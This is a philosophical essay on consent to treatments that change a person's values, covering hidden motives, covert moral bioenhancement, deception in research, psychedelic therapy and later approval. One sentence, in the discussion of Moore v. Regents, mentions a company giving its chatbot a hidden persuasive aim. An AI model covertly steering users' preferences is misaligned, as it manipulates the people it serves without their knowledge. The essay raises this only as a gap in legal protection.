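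Everything the doctor said was true, and the campaigner knows what the drug will do. Whether she deceived him depends on what she led him to believe. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* defines deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, which a misleading omission can do. Concealment alone is not deception. Dougherty notes that he conceals his own address from his readers without deceiving them. If the doctor said "I'd recommend this for you", she led the campaigner to think she had his interests in mind, and so deceived him. If he already assumed she did and she only described the drug, she may just have left his mistake uncorrected.

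### How a hidden motive could invalidate consent

A motive can be evidence of unmentioned effects. If the campaigner knew about the flats, he would have reason to ask whether the drug affects his politics more than the doctor admitted, and whether she undersold the anger-management course. People can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to stress. But the motive is useful evidence only if he has nothing better. If an independent doctor has checked everything and recommends the same drug at the same dose, he learns little more about what will happen to him from knowing about the flats.

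The campaigner might still object, because he may be willing to give up his cause for his own peace of mind but not for a landlord's profit. If so, the doctor's motive is a deal-breaker, and on Dougherty's 2013 view the campaigner's consent is invalid.

Dougherty describes a real case of hidden motives. Ana Margarita Martinez, who lived in Florida, married Juan Pablo Roque believing he was a fellow dissident. He disappeared, and a few days later he revealed on television in Havana that he was a spy sent to infiltrate the dissident community. Martinez sued the Cuban government, arguing in part that the fraud had invalidated her consent to sex, and won millions of dollars. The award only weakly supports her argument, because Cuba did not contest the case. Roque had also disguised his career and loyalties, so we can't tell how much his motives mattered by themselves.

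The campaigner's trust in his doctor gives him another reason to complain. Patients rarely weigh every risk themselves. They rely on the doctor to have weighed some of them already, and to have rejected treatments that would be worse for them. The campaigner agreed partly because he thought his doctor had done this for his sake. Car buyers do not usually rely on the dealer in this way.

Hidden motives are also more worrying when the treatment changes a person's preferences. A surgeon's reasons for replacing a hip make no difference to the patient once the hip is in. But the campaigner's new preferences will keep serving the doctor's interests for as long as the campaigner has them, and he may not mind much when he learns the doctor's motives.

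### Why many motives can stay private

A customer's consent to a haircut is valid even if the hairdresser dislikes the customer and is working only for the money. In business, people may even disguise what they want. In Dougherty's example, Smith plays down her interest in leasing a car from Jones, and Jones misleads Smith about the lowest price Jones would accept, yet they can still reach a valid agreement. People also have mixed motives and often don't know their own, so very little consent would be valid if it required knowing the other party's reasons.

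Privacy also limits what people must disclose. Lazenby and Gabriel imagine Joanna, who has a sexual dream that her partner would find abhorrent. She doesn't have to tell him about it before they next have sex, even if knowing would put him off. They think people need room for thoughts and fantasies that nobody else judges. But they suggest that intentions probably don't have the same protection, because keeping them secret does much less to help relationships develop.

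The doctor can therefore keep her dislike of the campaigner's politics to herself, but she can't claim privacy for a plan to use a prescription to damage his campaign. It is harder to judge a doctor who sincerely thinks the drug will help him and is also pleased about what it will do to the campaign. One test is whether she would have recommended it to a similar patient whose politics she shared. If she would, she can keep her pleasure private, but if not, her politics have replaced a medical reason, and he should know.

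### *Moore v. Regents* and the doctor's duty to disclose

American courts dealt with a doctor's hidden reasons in the case of John Moore, a leukaemia patient at the UCLA Medical Center. According to Moore's complaint, his doctor, David Golde, told him in October 1976 that he had reason to fear for his life and needed his spleen removed. Moore signed a consent form without knowing that Golde and a researcher, Shirley Quan, had arranged to take parts of the spleen for research unrelated to his care.

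For the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle to UCLA, where Golde took samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde told him the visits were necessary for his health. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was assured that they had none. Meanwhile, Golde had developed a cell line from them, which the university patented. He had also acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that wanted to exploit the cell line.

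In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that Moore would have a case if these allegations, which no court had yet tried, were true. Before asking for consent, a doctor must tell the patient about any research or financial interest he has that is unrelated to the patient's health but could influence his advice. If he doesn't, the patient may sue him for breach of duty or for treatment without informed consent.

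The judges treated the motive mainly as evidence about the quality of the advice. A doctor is supposed to weigh a procedure's benefits to the patient against its risks. One who also wants to do research may be tempted to order a procedure that offers the patient little or nothing. Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not affect Moore's health. The judges accepted this for a doctor who thinks of the research only after the removal, but reasoned that a doctor who already has it in mind may let it influence his recommendation, perhaps unconsciously. Golde could therefore have a duty to disclose even though the operation had a medical purpose and Moore's condition improved after it.

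The duty does not require a doctor to disclose an interest that plays an insignificant part in recommending a procedure the patient needs, or to look after the patient's finances. The judges acknowledged that hearing about a doctor's interests could distract patients from their health, but they thought patients should decide for themselves what is best for them.

Under this rule, the campaigner's doctor should have told him about her flats. If she owned none but hated his politics, it would be less clear whether she had to tell him so, because the judges mentioned only research and economic interests. Their reasoning seems to cover political motives too, since these can distort a doctor's judgement just as badly.

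The rule does not extend far beyond doctors. The judges held that Quan, the university and the companies had no duty of their own to obtain Moore's informed consent, and could be liable only because of Golde's actions. A similar rule would leave out many who might want to change people's preferences, including a company that gives its chatbot a hidden persuasive aim.

#### Whether Moore would have refused

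A patient's consent can be valid even if the doctor broke a duty to disclose. Justice Mosk, who dissented in *John Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), agreed that doctors have this duty but called the remedy "largely illusory". To win damages, a patient must prove that he would have refused if he had known, and also that no reasonably prudent person in his position would have agreed. Mosk thought hardly anyone would believe that a prudent leukaemia patient would refuse to have his spleen removed when he needed it out. He also objected that disclosure lets patients refuse but doesn't entitle them to agree in return for a share of the profits.

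Moore's consent to the operation was probably valid on the deal-breaker test too, unless he would have insisted on a different doctor. His complaint about the later visits is much stronger, because he might well have stayed in Seattle if he had known that Golde wanted the samples for his own purposes.

What a reasonably prudent person would do is a poor test for preference change. Many reasonable people would give up a political campaign for a calmer life, even on a landlord's advice. The campaigner objects because of what he in particular cares about, and a jury might think his objection unreasonable just because it doesn't share his commitment.

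### Starting from the duties of the person who asks

A theory of consent has to explain why the doctor's silence about their reasons seems to matter when the car dealer's does not. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer treat consent as a transaction that must be fair. Dougherty explains that this approach starts with the duties of the person asking for consent, which plausibly include duties not to coerce, to disclose certain information and to avoid certain kinds of deception. If that person breaches one of these duties, the consent is invalid.

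Dougherty calls accounts of this kind "duty-first". He contrasts them with "awareness-first" accounts, which begin with what people must know about something to consent to it, and may then derive from that what others have to tell them. He doesn't think we have to choose between them, since deception may undermine consent in more than one way.

A duty-first account handles hidden motives well. The dealer's customer and the doctor's patient may be equally ignorant, but the dealer had no duty to reveal his lowest price. The account can also distinguish a patient whose doctor hid her flats from one who wasn't listening when the doctor mentioned them. Both patients lack the same fact, so on an awareness-first account, neither has validly consented if valid consent requires knowing it. The doctor who mentioned the flats would only be less to blame.

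It is hard to say which duties invalidate consent when broken. A doctor who lies to a patient about her own golf handicap breaks a minor duty, but the patient's consent to treatment is still valid. In medicine, the law and professional codes provide much of the answer, as long as they are reasonably just. Friends, employers and companies that want to change someone's preferences often have no such code.

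One possible test, which Dougherty discusses in connection with sex, is what people expect. Lies about income are so common that discovering one may not feel like a deep harm, whereas nobody expects a partner to be an impostor. Similarly, we expect a car dealer to want our money, but we don't expect a doctor to prescribe a drug for the benefit of landlords. The test gives sensible results in both cases, but it would mean that people lose protection as abuse becomes more common. If doctors took secret payments so often that patients came to expect it, hiding a payment would no longer count against consent.

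Another possibility is a duty not to deceive people about anything that matters to their decision. Dougherty notes that the idea of a fair transaction may imply this duty, because such deception is a standard example of manipulation. But then the theory would be nearly as demanding as his own deal-breaker view, which many people find too strict.

A better way to identify the duty is to ask what the person seeking consent has invited the other to rely on. A doctor or friend who gives advice invites trust that it is for the other person's benefit, but a dealer usually doesn't. This duty is narrower than a duty to disclose everything that matters, and a doctor's duty doesn't weaken when other doctors abuse their patients' trust.

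### Moral enhancement in secret

The doctor could have revealed her motive and risked a refusal, but some ways of changing people's values might not work at all if those people knew about them. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, discusses changing people's moral attitudes or motives by biological means, for example with a drug that increases empathy. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that such moral bioenhancement is necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or make life not worth living.

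Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret too. He assumes that it is necessary, safe and effective, and admits that these are demanding assumptions. In his example, doctors give children the enhancement along with their vaccinations. The parents don't know about it, it doesn't appear in the children's medical records, and even the doctors might not know. The parents' agreement to a vaccination would not be valid consent to the enhancement, but a compulsory programme does not rely on consent.

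Crutchfield treats the programme as a matter of public health and compares a secret version with an open one. He argues that the secret version would be more likely to prevent the catastrophe because fewer people could avoid it. The state would not need fines or prison to enforce it, so rich people could not escape by paying the fines. He concedes that an open programme would be more transparent and would better promote solidarity and perhaps trust, and that discovery of a secret one could destabilise society, but he thinks these considerations matter less.

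His claim about liberty is doubtful. A state doesn't have to imprison people for refusing if they don't know there is anything to refuse, but those people have also lost the chance to refuse, protest or vote the programme out.

Crutchfield's argument about autonomy bears more directly on preference change. He thinks autonomy requires being able to embrace one's values as one's own. Someone who knows that the state gave him a drug to change his values will find this hard, whereas someone who doesn't know has no reason to disown them. Crutchfield concludes that giving the drug secretly damages autonomy less than giving it openly. But he also says that the new capacities are not the person's own, so secrecy seems to preserve only the feeling that they are.

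He also points out that unnoticed influences affect our moral behaviour all the time. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost. This is a fair point against the view that autonomy requires freedom from all such influences. But finding a dime affects someone for a few minutes, while the drug is supposed to change the person permanently.

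In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* (2019), Zambrano questions how far compulsory enhancement is a matter of public health, and argues that Crutchfield overlooks two reasons why an open programme would respect autonomy better. Crutchfield rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he goes further and argues that enhancement should be compulsory and secret. As he acknowledged in 2019, however, anyone who accepts his original argument but thinks secret enhancement is unacceptable should reject compulsory enhancement as well.

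### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Researchers sometimes have to mislead people too, but they can ask permission first. They may use the balanced placebo design to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of expecting it to work. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo, and within each half, researchers tell some people the truth about which they are getting and tell the others the opposite. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, point out that this deceives participants in two of the four groups. If the researchers told everyone the truth, the experiment could not separate the two effects.

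In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, Wendler (1996) proposes "second order consent", also known as authorised deception, in which researchers tell people before they enrol that the study involves deception. US rules allow something similar in some low-risk studies, where participants can agree in advance to be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research" (William & Mary, *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*).

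Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, thinks that deception is incompatible with the usual standard of informed consent, but that some deceived participants can still choose rationally and autonomously, though indirectly. This seems right if a participant knows that the researchers will mislead him about something and that an ethics committee has approved the deception, because he then knows what kind of risk he is taking even though he doesn't know what is being hidden.

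Universities put strict limits on this kind of permission. William & Mary allows deception only in studies with minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *342. Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* says deception must not increase the risks beyond what fully informed participants would accept. Radford University (2024) bans deception about studies likely to cause physical pain or severe distress, and requires researchers to explain any deception as soon as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Davis, on the blog of the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, lists the condition that researchers not use deception to get people to cooperate. The campaigner's doctor would fail Davis's condition if she hid her reason to get him to say yes.

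### Advance permission for a lasting change of values

Suppose the doctor had asked the campaigner whether she could recommend treatments without giving her reasons, and he had said yes. He would have given up his claim to hear some of them, but probably not the one about the flats, because he might have imagined that she was busy or wanted to write a research paper. To rely on his permission, she would have to tell him that she might gain from the change in what he cares about, and ask whether he still didn't want to know how. If he still didn't, it is hard to see what complaint he would have about her motive.

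It is harder to give advance permission for the change itself to stay secret. The limits on deception in research work much less well when a study causes a lasting change in a participant's values. When researchers explain a placebo study afterwards, the participant can react with the values he had when he enrolled. Someone whose values have changed will react with the new ones, and withdrawing his data won't bring the old ones back.

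An ethics committee could ask whether a man would have accepted a change in his preferences if he had known everything, given the values he had before the change. To answer that, the committee would have to know him well. It can estimate how most people would feel about a week of headaches, but not how much a particular man would mind losing his interest in politics.

The idea of minimal risk doesn't settle the matter either, because a committee might judge a study low-risk if it changed people's values about as much as friends and advertisements do in daily life. Those everyday influences pull people in different directions, and people can often notice and resist them. A secret programme that pushes someone steadily in one direction is different, even if each step is no bigger than the effect of an advertisement.

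Advance consent is most plausibly valid when the person knows what will change but not how. Suppose an addict hates his craving and lets a therapist spend six weeks trying to weaken it. The technique works only if he doesn't know what it is, but a second therapist knows the details and can stop the treatment. His consent could well be valid, because he chose what would change and, since he still wants to be rid of the craving, can judge the result by the standard he started with.

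If he instead told the therapist to change his values in whatever way she thought best, his permission would cover almost any result, including a change that made him happy to accept further changes. She could not tell from such a general agreement what he would have refused.

A novice who enters a monastery arguably gives such open-ended permission, since he expects to come out with different values and can't say exactly what they will be. But he can find out what the monks believe, argue with them, and leave if he dislikes how he is changing. His consent to the later changes comes partly from staying once he has seen what they involve. If the monks hid their aims until he shared them, they would have only his original agreement to rely on.

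## Changes a person cannot fully understand beforehand

Suppose the monks hide nothing from the novice. They explain their rules and aims and tell him how many people leave. He may still have no idea what it is like to live with a monk's values. The American philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences, meaning the values and aims they use to judge important choices. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she asks whether anyone can rationally choose such an experience. Bioethicists have since asked whether a patient can give informed consent to one.

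### Two kinds of transformation

A transformation is epistemic if it teaches someone what an experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting Vegemite for the first time. The idea draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Even if she has read everything about the physics of colour, she doesn't know what it is like to see red.

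A transformation is personal if it changes someone's core preferences. Tasting Vegemite doesn't do this. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, is usually both epistemically and personally transformative, because new parents learn what it is like to have a child and also rearrange their priorities around the child.

The usual method for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a depressed man rates his present life at 4. An ordinary antidepressant has a 60% chance of raising it to 8 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 3 through side effects. Taking the drug is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so he should take it. He doesn't know what will happen, but he can imagine each outcome well enough to rate it.

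Suppose a different drug has a 60% chance of giving him a new outlook on life. If he can't imagine that outlook, he has no number to put in place of the 8. If his preferences will change too, he needs two numbers. The new outlook might be worth 3 by his present preferences and 9 by his later ones. The drug is then worth 3 if he uses the first number and 6.6 if he uses the second, so he should refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second. The method doesn't determine which number he should use, and he can't decide by imagining the later outlook, because he doesn't know what it is like.

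Paul doesn't think statistics about other people can settle a choice that a person can't fully understand beforehand. If someone who wants to stay childless has a child because parents report more satisfaction in surveys, Paul thinks they have handed an important personal decision to experts. In her view, people facing such choices have to decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

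Other philosophers think people know more in advance than Paul allows. Harman suggests that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone some evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can start by imagining babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have had the transformative part, so having a child would not be transformative for them. This reply preserves her definition, but it means a doctor can't call a treatment transformative without knowing what the patient has already experienced.

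### From rational choice to informed consent

Paul's argument is about choosing well, and people can validly consent to things they have chosen badly. To reach a conclusion about informed consent, the argument needs further premises:

1. A patient gives informed consent to a treatment only if they understand the facts that are material to their decision.
2. What the treatment would be like, and how it would change what they value, are material facts.
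3. If the treatment is transformative, the patient can't understand these facts beforehand.
4. Therefore, nobody can give informed consent to a transformative treatment.

The first premise is standard in medical ethics, though people disagree about how much a patient must understand. The doctor in this argument might know a great deal but be unable to convey it to the patient, so the argument does not depend on the doctor saying too little. John Doe's doctors, by contrast, knew too little themselves.

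The second premise seems right about values. A patient doesn't need to know what size of needle the nurse will use, but does need to know that a treatment may cause infertility, because infertility bears on what they want from life. A change in what they want must be at least as important. It is less obvious that they need to know what the change would be *like*. Doctors accept a man's consent to the removal of a leg even though he has never lived without it.

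The third premise treats two kinds of understanding as one. The campaigner against evictions can understand the statement that he may stop caring about the campaign, but he can't know what not caring would be like. One might object that he understands enough if he knows that the treatment may change him in ways nobody can fully describe. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Edward Jacobs, an Oxford researcher, replies that a patient either understands the material facts or doesn't, and that doctors would not excuse such a gap for any other treatment. His reply works only if what the patient lacks is material, and the example of the leg suggests that patients may lack a good deal of this kind of knowledge.

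### What psychedelic therapy does to values

In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as LSD or psilocybin with a therapist's support before, during and after the session. This therapy is a useful test of the argument because patients come for help with a particular problem and sometimes leave with different priorities. Jacobs describes a trial for smokers who, on average, smoked 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times. Those who succeeded often said that giving up smoking was one of the least important effects of the study. In another study, researchers recorded a lasting switch to a vegetarian diet, which recovery from an illness doesn't easily explain.

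Such changes are not always welcome. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, which Jacobs cites, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better, and 5% said they had changed for the worse. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25% and 7%.

The best evidence about values comes from a randomised trial. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 89 healthy volunteers who took 10 mg of psilocybin (30 people), 25 mg (30) or a placebo (29). Participants rated how much each of 50 values and attitudes had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). On day 85, the average rating was 0.49 in the 10 mg group, 0.47 in the 25 mg group and 0.10 in the placebo group. Both psilocybin groups reported larger increases in self-acceptance,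 appreciation of life and concern for others than the placebo group did.

These changes are small on average, less than half a step on the scale. They may also reflect participants' expectations, since psilocybin's effects are so strong that most people could probably tell whether they had taken it. The questionnaire also relied on participants' memories of how they used to be. When the researchers measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the session in the same trial, they found no difference between the groups. They found no effect on personality either. They also ran many statistical tests on a fairly small sample, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

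There is similar evidence about beliefs. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues surveyed 866 people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony, though their main before-and-after comparisons cover only 122. Six months later, these people had moved away from the view that reality is purely physical by about 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate shift. The researchers also compared 30 depressed patients given psilocybin with 29 given escitalopram, a common antidepressant, and found a shift only in the psilocybin group.

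A belief about the nature of reality could affect what someone cares about, but it is not itself a preference. The survey had no control group, and the people who signed up may already have been open to such ideas. A later study by Nayak and colleagues may also weaken the finding. It followed people over time and found little or no change in these beliefs, according to the commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*.

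In the survey, people who felt more emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony tended to change their beliefs more, and this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Psychedelics also make people more suggestible for a while, so a patient might pick up the views of whoever is in the room. This matters for consent even if the average shift is small, because a doctor who describes only the drug has left out part of what may change the patient.

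Longer follow-ups are better evidence of how important the session seemed to patients than of how much their values changed. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer*, a review, describes patients followed for up to four and a half years after taking psilocybin. Between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the question and when it was asked, rated the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. A person can feel this way about a wedding or a funeral and still want much the same things as before.

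Interviews give a more dramatic picture. *A Transformative Trip?* (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, 2024) tested whether psychedelic experiences fit Paul's description. It drew on interviews with 26 retreat participants, of whom 20 reported insights that they seemingly couldn't have reached without the drug, and 25 reported a change in their identity, values, desires or behaviour. But people who go on a retreat often hope to change, and they may be keen to say that they have.

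Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, cites a study of people who reported inner changes after taking ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, at a retreat. Their friends and families did not observe these changes. She thinks a session is usually an epiphany, a vivid glimpse of another way of seeing things, and that lasting change comes from the choices someone makes in the following weeks. If so, the person who signed the consent form is still making the choices when most of the change happens. This account fits people who slip back into old habits better than it fits the smokers, some of whom seem to have lost interest in cigarettes after very few sessions.

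*Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?* (2024) finds little evidence so far that taking psychedelics transforms people in the way Paul describes. It adds that some common medical experiences may be just as transformative, and patients can plainly consent to those. The later trial of healthy volunteers broadly supports the first claim, at least for the average person. But that is little help to a patient who turns out to be an exception, and nobody can yet predict which patients will be.

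### Two functions of consent

Jacobs accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that it makes psychedelic therapy impermissible. He thinks informed consent has two functions in medicine. It is meant to prevent trespass, by ensuring that nobody treats patients without their permission, and to help patients choose what fits their values. Consent fails in the second function if a Jehovah's Witness agrees to an operation without realising that it involves a blood transfusion, when there was an alternative.

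People can give permission while knowing very little. In one of Jacobs's examples, someone pays $20 to roll a die and gets a surprise if they roll a 1, without knowing how many sides the die has or what the surprise is. They may be foolish to play, but they have plainly agreed to. Jacobs thinks that medicine should demand more understanding than gambling does, and that patients can reach this higher standard if doctors prepare them properly. He endorses Smith and Sisti's "enhanced" consent process, in which doctors warn patients that they may, for example, become more spiritual. He would also have doctors say that the session may be one of the most meaningful experiences of patients' lives, and that not everyone finds it a good one.

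In Jacobs's view, no amount of preparation fulfils the second function, because a patient can't match a treatment to their values if they can't grasp one of the outcomes and don't know which values they will have when it arrives. The doctor can help them decide whether to go ahead without knowing these things, but not work out whether the treatment will suit them. He therefore suggests dropping the word "informed" and calling the patient's agreement something like a "reflective commitment".

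If he is right, the argument from transformative experience does not undermine the validity of consent. Doctors also have a duty to help patients choose well, but that duty cannot require them to convey information that is impossible to convey.

Whether the two functions separate neatly depends on which account of missing facts is correct. Suppose the campaigner would have refused psilocybin if he had known what it is like not to care about evictions. On Dougherty's 2013 view, that missing fact is a deal-breaker, so the campaigner's consent doesn't even prevent trespass. Bromwich and Millum, and probably Lazenby and Gabriel, would count his consent as valid, because the doctor isn't withholding anything she could have told him. Their accounts are more plausible here, since Dougherty's implies that two people who marry might both fail to give valid consent because of something about married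 life that neither could have known.

### Wanting to leave one's present state

Some defenders of psychedelic therapy think patients can often satisfy even the second function. A severely depressed patient may not know what recovery through psilocybin would be like, but does know what depression is like and wants it to end. If the treatment often helps and rarely makes things worse, choosing it fits the patient's values. The patient needs only good evidence that the new outlook would probably be better than the present one, and doesn't have to be able to imagine it.

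In Paul's own example of a medical choice, a blind saxophonist is offered an operation that would let him see. He has built his career and his understanding of the world around sound and touch, and he has no wish to escape his life. The operation threatens something he values, whereas the depressed patient would mostly lose something they hate. McKinnon's reasoning about gender transition is closer to the depressed patient's case. For many trans people, staying as they are almost certainly means being unhappy, so they can rationally choose to transition without knowing how likely they are to be happy afterwards.

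This is a good reply for desperate patients, but its strength depends on how likely the treatment is to harm them. Psychedelic trials have usually been small, with careful screening and a lot of support. The depression trial that Timmermann and colleagues used excluded anyone with a personal or close family history of psychosis. Jacobs mentions a trial for treatment-resistant depression in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour. The reply is weaker for a smoker who would like to quit but is otherwise content.

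A second difficulty is that the drug may change more than the patient wants changed. The campaigner, if he were depressed, might be desperate to be rid of his depression and equally determined to keep his politics. He could be sure that he wants the depression to end and still not know whether to risk his politics to end it. He would have a strong reason to take the risk if nothing else worked. But in the one published comparison that Jacobs cites, psilocybin therapy and a standard treatment didn't differ significantly in their effect on depression. A patient who hasn't yet tried the standard treatment may be able to relieve his depression without risking his values.

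### Whether the argument proves too much

Psychedelics are only one case. In *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) argue that the problem is especially serious across medicine, because patients make these decisions with clinicians who have more power and expertise. They also describe a dilemma for clinicians. If clinicians treat a transformative decision as an ordinary one, they give the patient information the patient may be unable to use, but if they treat it as transformative, they can't tell whether they are helping the patient decide well.

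A doctor can't always avoid the dilemma by refusing to treat. Parents whose baby is gravely ill may have to choose between the child's death and the child's life with a severe disability, and either outcome will change the parents. If nobody can consent to a transformative outcome, these parents can't validly consent to any option, including doing nothing.

In *Unexpecting* (2025), Räsänen applies the idea to abortion. Sakr, in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025), interprets Räsänen as suggesting that consent to abortion is less stable than many people assume, because a woman can't fully understand beforehand what it will mean to her. Sakr replies that the same is true of emigrating, changing religion or having chemotherapy, so the argument would undermine consent to almost every major decision. It also applies to continuing a pregnancy, often more strongly, yet nobody demands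 a special consent procedure for giving birth. Sakr worries that legislators will use the argument against abortion alone, since others have used similar claims to justify waiting periods.

Sakr's objection is convincing against anyone who concludes that consent to a transformative treatment is invalid. Jacobs can accept most of it, because he thinks people can validly agree to marriage or psychedelic therapy without knowing how it will change them. Pregnancy is also an imperfect comparison for psychedelic therapy, because a pregnant woman may face a transformative experience whichever option she chooses, while a patient who turns down psilocybin can usually expect to keep his values.

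Sakr also argues that the legal requirements for consent are much weaker than those philosophers propose. Doctors must disclose material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, and patients must choose voluntarily, but patients don't have to predict who they will become. This is reassuring for doctors who fear being sued, but it doesn't settle the moral question, since the legal standard could be too low for a doctor who knows that a drug may change a patient's values.

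### Testimony, trial periods and staged consent

Former patients can tell a new patient what frightened them, whether their marriages survived and what they stopped caring about. They can't give him the experience itself, just as a colleague's description of red can't give Mary the experience of seeing it. To judge what their accounts imply for him, he also has to know whether he resembles them. In a hypothetical example from Moss, whose argument is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't conclude that her own chance is a half. Similarly, someone with strong political commitments may learn little from volunteers who had none. Clinics that arrange such conversations could include people whom the treatment disappointed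 or harmed, and friends who knew a former patient before and after treatment.

A trial period can teach a person things that testimony can't. Someone considering a move to a city can rent a flat there for a month, learn what living there is like, and go home. This works because a month in a city rarely changes what a person wants from life. A trial of a values-altering drug, however, might cause the change the patient was trying to assess. Starting with a smaller dose may not solve this problem, since volunteers in a study by Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues reported about as much change after 10 mg of psilocybin as after 25 mg.

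In staged consent, the patient agrees to one part of a treatment at a time and can stop between parts. Long psychotherapy works roughly like this. Neither side knows where it will lead, but the therapist can explain new risks as they appear, and the patient can leave. Jacobs points out that changes after a psychedelic session may come too quickly for this. A patient who withdraws halfway through a session is also still under the influence of the drug. Therapists can still ask for consent to some parts of the session separately. Some underground practitioners ask permission to touch a patient before the drug is taken, and ask again while it is working. The second question gives the patient a chance to refuse. Agreement at that point should not allow the therapist to do anything the patient ruled out when sober, because the drug may have made him easier to persuade.

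Consent in stages is more useful if Caporuscio is right that the real change comes later, through decisions made with a clear head. The patient could then consider each step, such as leaving a job or joining a religious group, before taking it. But if a single session has already altered his values, he may no longer see a reason to stop. Saks and Golshan, whom Jacobs quotes, make this point about psychoanalysis by comparing it to a religious conversion.

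The patient can partly guard against this by recording his standard before he starts. Suppose the campaigner agrees to two sessions, a month apart. Before the first, he writes down that losing interest in evictions would be a reason to stop, and he names a friend whom the therapist may ask about it. A month later he feels well and wants the second dose, but the friend says he has missed every meeting. The note gives the therapist a reason to postpone the second session and ask why he stopped going, which she would not have had if she relied on his present contentment. It doesn't show that the change is bad for him, since he may have good reasons for spending his evenings elsewhere.

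## Whether approval after the change can justify it

Suppose the doctor lies to the campaigner and says the drug won't affect his politics. A year later he has stopped caring about evictions, sleeps well and sees more of his children. The doctor confesses, and he tells her he is glad she lied, because he would never have taken the drug otherwise. On most accounts his consent was invalid when he gave it. But the duty she broke was owed to him, and if he has no complaint now, it may seem that she didn't wrong him.

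### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers first worked out this argument to defend paternalism. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for their own welfare, and bases its justification on the person's actual consent. Carter's condition, quoted in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (VanDeVeer, 1979), is met if the person agrees beforehand, agrees afterwards, or is disposed to agree afterwards if someone asks or supplies a relevant fact.

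In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a passer-by who has no time to warn him pulls him back. Once the man hears about the bridge, he doesn't mind. His approval is convincing because the rescue didn't change what he wants. He judges it by the same wish to stay alive that he had before. But his approval may not be what justifies the rescue. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the passer-by acted rightly even if the man later condemns the interference, as long as the passer-by didn't know he would. The man's objection only makes it wrong to interfere again.

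VanDeVeer, whose *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986) defends a paternalism that respects autonomy, had two objections to relying on later consent. First, a person keeps a right until they give it up, so it is mysterious how giving it up on Tuesday could make an act on Monday permissible. Second, people can be glad that someone wronged them. If a gang knocks a man out and he misses a flight that explodes in the air, he will be grateful that he wasn't on it, but he hasn't consented to the attack.

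In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) accepts that gratitude is not consent. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad he did it and still ask him to pay for the bag. Chwang thinks the important part of consent is an attitude of not minding, which means giving up any claim to compensation. Since people can take this attitude before or after an act, he thinks later consent can have moral force too.

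On this view, the campaigner hasn't consented if he is glad of his new life but still wants an apology for the lie. If he doesn't want an apology, he has given up his complaint, but that doesn't mean he never had one. Chwang himself suggests that later consent may be a kind of forgiveness, and people forgive only those who have wronged them.

The doctor also has to act before she knows whether the campaigner will approve. VanDeVeer points out that lightning might kill a patient before he can approve. Chwang replies that a surgeon who relies on a patient's earlier consent is also relying on evidence, because someone may have misled her about what the patient said. This is true, but it doesn't help the campaigner's doctor. Unlike the passer-by at the bridge, she had plenty of time to ask, and she lied because she expected him to refuse.

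Chwang considers a similar case, in which Don Juan has sex with women despite their refusal because he knows that they won't mind afterwards. Most people would call this rape. Chwang doubts that the women clearly give later consent, but he accepts the verdict for the sake of argument and explains it by saying that sex needs special rules. Because sex is so intimate, a refusal at the time may outweigh earlier or later consent. If intimacy is the reason, the same rule should apply to changing what someone values.

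### When the change produces the approval

The drug changes the campaigner's standards, whereas the man at the bridge keeps his. Suppose that before taking the drug, the campaigner rates staying as he is at 8 and changing at 4. Afterwards he rates staying as he was at 3 and the change at 9. The change is 4 points worse than staying the same by his earlier ratings and 6 points better by his later ones. The argument from approval uses only the later ratings, which the drug produced.

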